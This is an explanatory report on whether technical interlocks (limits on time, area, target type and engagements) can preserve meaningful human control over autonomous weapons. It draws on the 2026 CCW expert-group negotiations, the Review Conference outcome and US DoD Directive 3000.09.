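# Can technical interlocks keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons?

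## Autonomous weapons, interlocks and human control: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces have used a few kinds since around 1980, mostly against incoming missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning now let engineers build them for more kinds of target in busier surroundings. Governments have argued for more than a decade over how much of the decision to use force must stay with people.

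One engineering answer is the interlock, a device or program that stops the weapon from acting unless set conditions hold. People write the targeting rule beforehand and the weapon cannot change it, which is meant to keep force within what people intended. It is hard to discuss whether this keeps human judgement over an attack, or only hides who made the judgement and when, without a few terms that engineers, lawyers and diplomats use differently.

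### From activation to engagement

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. More than twenty other states have adopted it. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), once the crew switches it to automatic, it goes through search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment with no operator input during the cycle. The radar sweeps the sky, and the computer works out how fast a detected object is moving and whether it is closing on the ship. If the figures fall within the programmed limits, the gun fires, and the radar checks whether the object is still coming. The cycle is automated for speed. The United States argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN arms talks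 in Geneva, that such a weapon hits incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies to an area, circles until its sensors detect something that fits its instructions, then dives and destroys itself along with the target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radars. The launch crew may have good reason to think enemy radars are in the area without knowing which will be switched on, or where. Ukrainian intelligence described a more recent case, the Russian V2U, in 2025. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the V2U can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets even where jamming has cut its radio link.

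Both kinds of weapon look for things that match a target profile, a description supplied by people, such as "radar emitting on these frequencies" or "fast object closing on the ship". This makes the word "select" ambiguous. Sari points out that it can cover both the operator's choice of a category and the machine's discovery of a member of that category, in which case target selection is never fully automatic. Or it can mean only the machine's part, in which case the definition leaves out what the human contributed.

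Most discussions start from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Many writers still quote the 2012 wording, which ends with "human operator". The change matters little because the newer text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The Geneva negotiators' provisional wording, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds "identify" to what the weapon does.

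The same US directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself the whole way. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so a munition sent to destroy that formation is semi-autonomous. The same munition is autonomous if it is sent to destroy any tank of a given model, because a model is not a discrete group.

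The line quickly blurs in practice. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks presumed to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander chose. A weapon's category can also depend as much on procedure as on hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

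Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and stop an engagement. They still count as autonomous because they can fire without anyone's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the popular jargon: a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

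### What a lock can test

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action unless a set condition is met. In a microwave oven, switches in the door latch cut power to the part that makes the microwaves, so pressing "start" does nothing until the door is closed. The military counterpart is the master arm switch in a combat aircraft. While it is set to "safe", pulling the trigger releases no weapon. Both mechanisms can only block an action, and a person or another system still has to start it. Neither tests whether the action is a good idea. The oven's switches detect only whether the door is closed, so the oven will still run with a metal fork inside.

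Now suppose that a loitering munition carries a lock that permits an attack only if all of these hold:

- less than 30 minutes have passed since launch;
- the munition is inside a stated area;
- it has received a valid authorisation code;
- the object below is a military vehicle.

Three of the four conditions (elapsed time, position and the code) are measured conditions, which the system reads almost directly from an instrument or a string of digits. The fourth, "the object is a military vehicle", is an inferred condition, which the system has to conclude from uncertain evidence, such as the shape and heat of something seen from above. A lock can test measured conditions reliably, but its test of an inferred condition is only as good as the sensing and classification behind it.

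In a hypothetical example, the classifier recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. If a road carries 20 military vehicles and 380 civilian ones, the classifier will on average flag 19 of each as military. Half of the vehicles the lock clears for attack will then be civilian, even if the lock never malfunctions.

The problem is older than machine learning. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing by Article 36, a British group that works on the control of weapons, discusses sensor-fused artillery shells. These shells search a patch of ground for objects that match a set of parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. The group called such features "proxy indicators". Tractors, lorries and school buses also have hot engines, and the group warned that a shell could mistake such a vehicle for a valid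 target.

Measurements can also be wrong, because clocks drift and an enemy can feed a satellite receiver false signals. But an engineer can usually state the error in seconds or metres and test the lock against it, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that might look like a tank. Inferences also differ in how far they go beyond what is measured. The United States' 2018 paper gives the example of electromagnetic frequencies that civilian objects generally do not emit. A sensor can measure whether a signal is present on such a frequency. Attributing that signal to an enemy radar is still an inference, but a far safer one than identifying an armoured vehicle from a warm engine.

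A measured condition can even stand in for a legal judgement if people have already made that judgement. The same US paper describes a weapon programmed to operate only within the grounds of an enemy headquarters. If the whole complex is a lawful target, the weapon only needs to check that it is within the boundary and does not need to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. People inferred that the complex was a lawful target when they drew the boundary, and the lock cannot detect whether that has since become false, for example because the enemy moved out and refugees moved in.

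### The three rules an attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sets three rules that any targeting rule has to respect.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Whether an object is a military objective often depends on how it is being used. A lorry carrying shells to the front is a military objective, but it no longer is one a week later when it carries flour to a village. A classifier that always identified the make of a lorry correctly would therefore still not establish whether the lorry was a military objective.

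*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Destroying a parked ammunition lorry may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded block of flats. No instrument measures either the harm or the advantage, and *Killer Robots* (2013), by the group Article 36, argues that there is no way to explain where the tipping point lies, so the rule requires a person's moral judgement. The US government does not dispute that somebody must make the assessment, but its 2018 paper holds that the machine need not, because commanders can make it themselves and then limit where and against what the weapon operates.

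*Precautions in attack* are the steps that the people who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. If bombing a bridge at three in the morning would achieve as much as bombing it at rush hour, the commander should bomb it at three. Precautions include target verification, the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an operator can fulfil that duty before launching a weapon that will find its own target. The answer also affects proportionality because, as Sari observes, an attacker cannot weigh the harm of attacking a military objective before establishing that there is one.

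### "Control" and "judgment"

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36's paper *Killer Robots*, in April 2013. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" alone meant very little. It asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, with three minimum requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects of the weapon.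 A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The paper also notes that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon for which no human has set certain parameters, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". This does not rule out every weapon that finds its own target. In its November briefing, the group accepted that if the area is small and fixed and the time window is short, a commander should be expected to know what else is at risk there and to apply the law accordingly. An interlock can enforce limits on area and time well because both can be measured. On this account, those limits contribute to human control by keeping the situation small enough for a person to understand.

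Others soon took up the phrase but dropped "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack, and urged anyone using it to say which.

The US standard is a few months older. Since November 2012 the Department of Defense has required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its 2018 paper the government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. It also distinguished judgement from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon might still press the approval button by reflex, with hardly any judgement, while automation might free another operator to think about the wider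 situation. Article 36 had used nearly the same example in 2013, a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, but concluded that control requires information, whereas the US government concluded that control is the wrong requirement.

This difference matters to anyone specifying an interlock. Under the US phrase, a well-made rule can carry out human judgement without a person deciding on each target, whereas under Article 36's phrase the rule counts only so far as somebody still understands the particular attack. Governments remain split along roughly this line. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that over 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, or of judgement and control, in Geneva in March 2026, while the US delegation rejected the words "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

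### Three moments at which a human can decide

People can decide when they write the rule, when they activate the weapon, and when the weapon is about to engage a particular target. Distinguishing these moments makes much of the disagreement easier to follow. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) lists three roughly corresponding kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through human–machine interaction during use.

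People can know different things at each moment. The engineers and officers who write a target profile have time, test data and legal advice, but they are considering a kind of object, not a particular one. The commander who activates the weapon knows the place and date, and may have a recent report of who is there. A person can assess the actual vehicle and whatever is next to it only at the moment of engagement, when there may be only a few seconds left or no radio link.

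With Phalanx, the gap between activation and engagement does little harm in most circumstances. The captain can see that the ship is on the open sea and under threat, and very few harmless things fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. The gap is much longer for a loitering munition that circles over a town for hours. Having a person approve each strike just before it happens does not necessarily close the gap. The Lieber Institute article cites accounts of Israel's Lavender system, which recommended human targets in Gaza to operators who spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike.

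A munition might be permitted to attack only one type of radar, within one stretch of countryside, for two hours. Lawyers and engineers approved that rule the year before, and an officer checked the area against the latest intelligence before launching. Ninety minutes after launch, a previously unknown radar switches on beside a farmhouse. Attacking it meets every condition in the interlock, so the munition dives. Several people made careful decisions, but none of them considered that radar or that farmhouse. If a human wrote the rule and a machine applied it, did the human judge the attack?

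## What the Geneva talks ask of human control

Governments have debated that question in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts specific kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had the task of drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the talks' name for autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. It has produced a fairly clear list of things for a designer to build, but the list contains no figures and is not yet binding.

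### What a designer would have to build

The group worked from a rolling text, a running draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of LAWS lawful, and listed measures by which states should ensure it. Most of the measures that concern the weapon itself translate into something an engineer could build:

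| Measure in the December text | What a designer could build | Can an interlock enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the duration | A clock that blocks attacks after a set time | Yes |
| Limit the area and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter | A check of the weapon's position against a stored boundary | Yes, while the position reading is sound |
| Limit the number of engagements | A counter that blocks attacks after the last permitted one | Yes |
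| Limit the types of target | A classifier, and a lock that blocks anything outside the target profile | Only as well as the classifier works |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Write-protected storage, and no learning during the mission | Largely |
| Allow timely deactivation and/or build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A stop command, a timer, or both | Partly: a lock can disarm the weapon when time runs out, but a stop command needs a radio link |
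| Restrict use to military objects | No direct equivalent | No |

A weapon can measure time, its position and the number of attacks it has made, so locks based on these are relatively easy to build. An attack counter is irrelevant to a loitering munition, which can attack only once, but it matters for a gun or a swarm. If a commander allows a swarm ten attacks, the drones have to share a count, and jamming may cut them off from each other. A cautious designer would give each drone a fixed share of the ten before launch.

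A "defined perimeter" could enclose one valley or half a country. The limits are meant to ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, and each government has to work out which settings achieve that. For example, two hours of operation over open sea might meet that standard even if ten minutes over a town would not.

The measure on mission parameters comes closest to requiring a fixed rule. A designer would store the target profile, the boundary and the time limit where the targeting software can read but not overwrite them, and would let only an authorised operator change them. This is not enough if the classifier keeps learning during the mission, because it could gradually accept more objects as "this type of radar" while the stored rule stayed the same. The designer therefore has to freeze the classifier as well. This risk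 is presumably why the measure mentions real-time machine learning.

The word "significantly" leaves room for smaller changes, but the text does not define how small. Most people would call it navigation if a munition altered its search pattern to avoid a storm, but it is less obvious how to classify the change if the munition extends its search by ten minutes because it has fuel left.

The "and/or" in the deactivation measure would allow a designer to fit a self-destruct timer and no radio link. The weapon would satisfy the measure even though nobody could call off an attack after launch.

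No lock can enforce the restriction to military objects, because an object's military status can change with its use. The list's call for a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, is just as hard to enforce. An interlock can require an authorisation code before the weapon arms, but it cannot detect whether the officer who typed the code assessed those obligations.

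Under the December text, states should also run realistic simulations of the weapon's use, provide understandable interfaces and counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They should review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. An update to the classifier would probably require another review.

All of this was provisional. The December text opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

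### What the final report left out

The Chair issued a new version on 5 June 2026, turned it into a draft final report on 7 July and circulated further suggestions in August. The Chair described this sequence in the opening statement at the last session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produces the transcripts, which are not official records.

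In the early hours of 5 September, the group adopted its final report, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Some accounts date the adoption to 4 September because the Chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that Friday evening, a diplomatic custom for meetings that overrun.

Much of the December list survived. According to the summary in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, states should operate LAWS under responsible human command and set appropriate limits on the operation's scale, target types, duration and area. They should also make it possible, as far as feasible, to stop or neutralise the weapon. If that paraphrase is close to the original wording, "as far as feasible" gives a designer more latitude than "in a timely manner" did.

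Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, says the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. The final version also measures compliance against IHL alone, while earlier drafts covered international law in general. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

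None of the four technical terms appears in the December text either, so they must have returned to the draft during 2026. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair discussed a paragraph whose terminology some delegations rejected because the terms were not agreed under IHL and had no shared interpretation, in those delegations' view. Many other delegations cared a great deal about the paragraph, so the Chair had added an explanation of what the terms meant. These were very probably the same four terms that were gone from the draft a day and a half later.

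The objection has some merit. A system might count as "explainable" if it displays a confidence score, or only if an officer can follow why it classified a vehicle as a tank, and these standards require very different designs. But the explanation was meant to resolve this ambiguity, and the final report left out the terms anyway.

Traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct what happened and why, is probably the biggest loss for an interlock. A traceable lock would log which conditions it tested, what the sensors read and who set the limits. Without the term, a designer who follows the list has no explicit instruction to keep such a log.

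The more practical problem with losing "design and development" is that a commander cannot switch on a perimeter lock that nobody built. The December text said that states must take the measures into account in the design, development and use of LAWS. If the duty applies only to use, it begins after the engineers have finished their work.

The Chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacture and transfer from the draft of 3 September. Under the December version of that paragraph, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that they cannot use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty. The Chair thought "should" might weaken existing obligations, so deleted the paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole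 package.

Further deletions followed. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria did not name the delegations, so the attribution to Russia and the United States relies on Human Rights Watch.

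The wording appears to have changed since the December text, which has "human judgement and control". Both the Chair and Türkiye later spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" can be read as describing only the judgement. This may be how the word "control" was kept, given that the US delegation had rejected the phrase "human control" in March.

### A category or a chosen group

Paragraph 25 of the report settles which weapons the list applies to. Under the first sentence of subparagraph (a), a weapon still counts as LAWS if people have only set the parameters of its targets, but under the second it does not count if the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". A government could therefore argue that a tight enough fixed rule amounts to choosing the group, so that a weapon bound by it would not count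 as LAWS.

On 4 September the Chair ruled out most of that argument by reading an understanding into the record, according to the United Nations transcript. Under this understanding, a "specific group" is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people only set a category, and the system determines which objects in that category to identify, select and engage, the weapon is still LAWS. The Chair then invited responses, and only Türkiye spoke, on other matters.

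Suppose an officer has pictures of three radar lorries in an orchard and sends munitions to destroy those three. The officer has determined the group. If the officer instead sends the same munitions to destroy any radar lorry of that model in the orchard, the system picks from a category, so the munitions are LAWS, even if the same three lorries are the only ones there. The two missions could use identical hardware and almost identical settings.

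A weapon with a fixed rule therefore still falls under the characterisation, even if the rule is tightened. The radar beside the farmhouse met every condition, but no person had picked it. The measures on duration, area and target types still apply even though a human wrote the rule, but a designer can use the rule to satisfy them.

The Chair also recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system can do. The group considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. So a manufacturer could not avoid the characterisation by marketing a munition for targets that operators select and describing its search mode as an extra.

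It is less clear what follows if an interlock disables the search mode. An attack on a vehicle the operator has marked seems to fall under the exclusion in the second sentence. But the munition can search again as soon as somebody moves the switch, and the recorded understanding does not cover that case.

Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted a stricter exclusion and asked for "group of specific targets", wording that Panama and Colombia credited to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Bangladesh argued that "specific group of targets" could let a system find individual targets within a broader category, while "specific targets" would require a human to have determined each one. South Korea and Spain thought a second "specific" added nothing. The Chair's recorded understanding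 keeps "specific group of targets" but rules out the broad reading that worried Bangladesh.

Ireland pointed out that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels, a problem that reordering the words cannot solve. Brazil had proposed that the exclusion should also depend on the moment and circumstances of the attack, and the Chair suggested adding "the moment of engagement".

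The United Nations transcript of the next day shows that delegations debated that phrase. Israel wanted to delete it, arguing that the critical judgement is already made once a person has determined the target. China pointed out that since the First World War some weapons have been set off by something other than the operator, who therefore cannot know the moment in advance. If the exclusion required a known moment, many weapons that nobody calls autonomous would count as LAWS. Britain preferred "circumstances", but Singapore replied that a state can set mission parameters but cannot determine the weather or what the enemy will do. The United States proposed "timing of attack". That idea seems to have prevailed, since 日本時事新聞 reports that the exclusion covers cases in which people decide both the specific target and the timing.

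Norway offered the most useful test of what counts as a specific group. Its delegate would exclude a single vehicle with a known number plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The convoy is a group because its tanks share a place and a time, which three known combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not. On this reading, the tank formation that scatters before the drone swarm arrives is probably no longer a specific group. The Chair's understanding leaves that open, because it requires only that personnel determined the grouping and does not specify how long their determination lasts.

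Whether a weapon counts as LAWS does not determine whether the weapon, or an attack with it, is lawful. Denmark reminded the meeting that IHL applies in both cases. The paragraph is also only a working characterisation of LAWS, and states can change it later.

### How governments read the result

At an earlier stage of the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair asked delegations whether people can in some situations exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. If they can, a well-made fixed rule may be enough. Most of the December measures are limits that people set in advance, but the text also calls for context-appropriate judgement and control across the weapon's whole life cycle, so it does not settle the question. The related dispute over when someone must verify the target concerns existing law.

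Türkiye's reading is the most favourable to fixed rules. In its statement just after the Chair's, it accepted the report on the understanding that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read paragraph 36(D), apparently the final version of the measure on mission parameters, as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. On that reading, a munition could change its route to escape a missile without a human approving the change. Türkiye added that the report does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data, which could make it harder for other states to check that a lock works.

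Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects LAWS to reduce harm. If every state followed Russia's approach, each could choose which measures to adopt from the December list. One government might require a perimeter lock and another only a trained operator, and both could say they had kept human control.

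The United States argues for a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it said that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can lower the risk to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is a serious argument against writing interlocks into a treaty, because a treaty that prescribed a particular safeguard might outlive the technology it was written for. It is weaker against limits on time, area and number of attacks, which do not depend on any particular technology.

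China's position is less clear. It supports further rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that every party could accept, but it abstained on 29 October when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution calling for a move to negotiations. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus against.

The states that want a treaty think existing law leaves too much open. Austria warned the preparatory meeting of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Bangladesh addressed fixed rules most directly, saying that human control should not end once people have defined a category of targets but should extend to the specific targets. A weapon with interlocks that perfectly limited target type, area and time would fail that test whenever it chose its own target. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted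 76 states in favour of opening treaty negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, bans those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Limits on time and place would be among the restrictions, but adding an interlock to a banned weapon would not make it permissible. The ICRC judged that the GGE could not agree on what to prohibit and restrict, and did little more than confirm general principles of IHL. It noted that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for one.

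### The Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026 to decide what should happen to the GGE's work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested fifteen days a year and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a five-year mandate, with the first edition of a non-binding document by the end of 2029.

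The conference endorsed the GGE's elements but did not open treaty negotiations. The legal news site Jurist attributes this to the consensus rule and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. It also cites the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

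Under the new mandate, the GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument. Its previous task was only to formulate elements for one. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028. The conference left the instrument's legal force open and asked the group to recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation will need consensus. Even a protocol would bind only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026.

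## What a weapon must pass under US Directive 3000.09

US programme managers already have rules to follow, while the Geneva group will still be drafting in 2028. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. The directive applies only to the Pentagon's people, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Much of it concerns who must approve a weapon, but several requirements amount to interlocks.

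Suppose a manager wants to develop the munition from the earlier example, which attacks one type of radar within one stretch of countryside for two hours.

### Which weapons need senior review

The manager first checks whether the directive applies. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles, and munitions that are unguided or that an operator steers by hand. It clearly covers the radar munition.

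The munition does not count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because the operator picks only a type of radar and not a "specific target group". A radio link with an abort button could make it operator-supervised, but only if the operator can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the munition dives within seconds of finding a radar, the operator would probably need a warning before the dive.

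The category and the intended use together determine whether senior officials must review the weapon:

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode meant to work autonomously | No |
| Operator-supervised, protecting a staffed base or crewed vehicle or ship from sudden or massed attacks by materiel (equipment, not people) | No |
| Operator-supervised, protecting deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels from materiel | No |
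| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, supervised or not | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

The radar munition belongs in the last row because it searches for things to destroy and does not defend anything. Adding a radio link would not change its classification. Phalanx fits the second row because it protects a crewed ship from missiles. A sentry gun that selects people does not fit that row, even if it is mounted on the fence of a base. The directive requires senior review for such a gun but does not ban it or any other kind of autonomous weapon.

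The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons only if they defended a crewed base or were on board the crewed platform they defended. The 2023 version also exempts those that protect uncrewed vehicles, or that protect a base or ship remotely over a network. This suits the way armed forces now spread out their sensors and launchers. But the supervisor of a distant launcher may not be able to see the surroundings in which the weapon will fire, as the captain of a ship with Phalanx can.

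The directive says department guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt. A working group of policy staff, lawyers and testing officials can advise on borderline cases, but only if a service or agency asks. A programme that interprets "semi-autonomous" broadly might therefore never have to defend that interpretation to the senior reviewers.

### Who approves, and who can waive the review

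The radar munition needs three approvals before formal development and three before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, so a manager who wants an interlock should have it in the design by then. Fielding means any operational use, including use of a prototype, so a programme cannot avoid the second round of review by sending a few trial munitions to a combat unit.

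In the first round, the officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement, that the target-selection logic accounts for risks to everything else nearby, and that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. In the second, they require evidence that tests covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, that lawyers have finished their review, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

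Before a weapon is fielded, tests must have shown that programmers can change the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A designer who wants the strongest possible lock could fail this check by burning a rule permanently into a chip. A rule that is locked during the mission but that authorised staff can change afterwards should pass.

Approval carries over to later variants unless their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference, so it is unclear whether adding a second model of radar to the target profile would count.

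Any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies such weapons. The waiver does not cover that paragraph or the general design and testing requirements. A weapon fielded under a waiver therefore still needs its safeguards, but no senior reviewer checks that it has them.

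### Requirements that amount to interlocks

The directive's closest equivalent to an interlock is a limit on time and place. A weapon must complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what commanders and operators intend. The 2012 text mentioned only time. Neither version gives figures, so someone has to turn the commander's intention into specific limits, such as two hours and a boundary on a map. An interlock can then enforce those limits, but it cannot detect whether they accurately reflect what the commander intended.

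If the weapon cannot keep to these limits, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. The 2012 version required it only to "seek" that input, so a munition could arguably have complied by sending a request and continuing without an answer. The newer wording requires an answer, so a munition without a working radio link must terminate the engagement. The directive does not specify whether an aircraft with a live warhead should then, for example, detonate in the air, dive into an empty field or fly home, a choice that matters a great deal over a town.

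The rules on lost communications have become looser. The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon with a degraded or lost link would not select and engage new targets by itself. For example, if jamming cut the link to a drone on its way to a lorry that an operator had marked, and the lorry had gone when the drone arrived, the drone had to be designed not to pick another lorry.

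The 2023 text no longer has the rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing their link. It mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only in a list of possible causes of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary states that minimising them does not mean "never engaging targets" to get the lowest possible risk, so the directive does not oblige a weapon to hold fire whenever the link drops. The change in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably replaces part of the old rule. If designers intend the drone to find a new lorry after losing its link, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior review, so officials can now approve a fallback that the old rule forbade. A manager who wants the older protection has to write it into the specification.

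Designers must also build in system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. For an interlock, this means protecting the stored boundary, timer and target profile from unauthorised changes. These measures do not stop an authorised officer from drawing the boundary too wide.

Operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions, and the interface must show which actions operators perform and which the system performs. None of this clearly requires an off switch that works after launch, but the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. If the radar munition uses AI and has no radio link, its designers would need to explain how they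 meet that principle, since a timer stops the munition only eventually and regardless of how it behaves.

The requirement to retest after changes is useful to interlock designers. Testers describe a weapon by its operating states, such as "searching", "armed" and "diving", and by a state transition matrix, which sets out how it can move between them. An interlock blocks one of those moves, say from "searching" to "diving", unless its conditions hold. A software update might accidentally open a second path to "diving" that bypasses the lock. Under the directive, testers must check for new states after an update and confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A change to the matrix may require another operational test of the whole system. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much of this testing to require.

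### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it never defines "appropriate". The US government wants the word to be flexible, which is reasonable for a policy that covers both ship defences and loitering munitions. But the standard gives designers no test to pass, and two review teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition.

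The directive also does not require anyone to decide on each target. It relies instead on what commanders or operators intended, and defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects they did not intend as targets, or unacceptable damage to things nearby. The munition that dives on the radar beside the farmhouse hits the type of radar the commander meant to destroy, in the right area and at the right time, so it has worked as intended unless the damage to the farmhouse is unacceptable.

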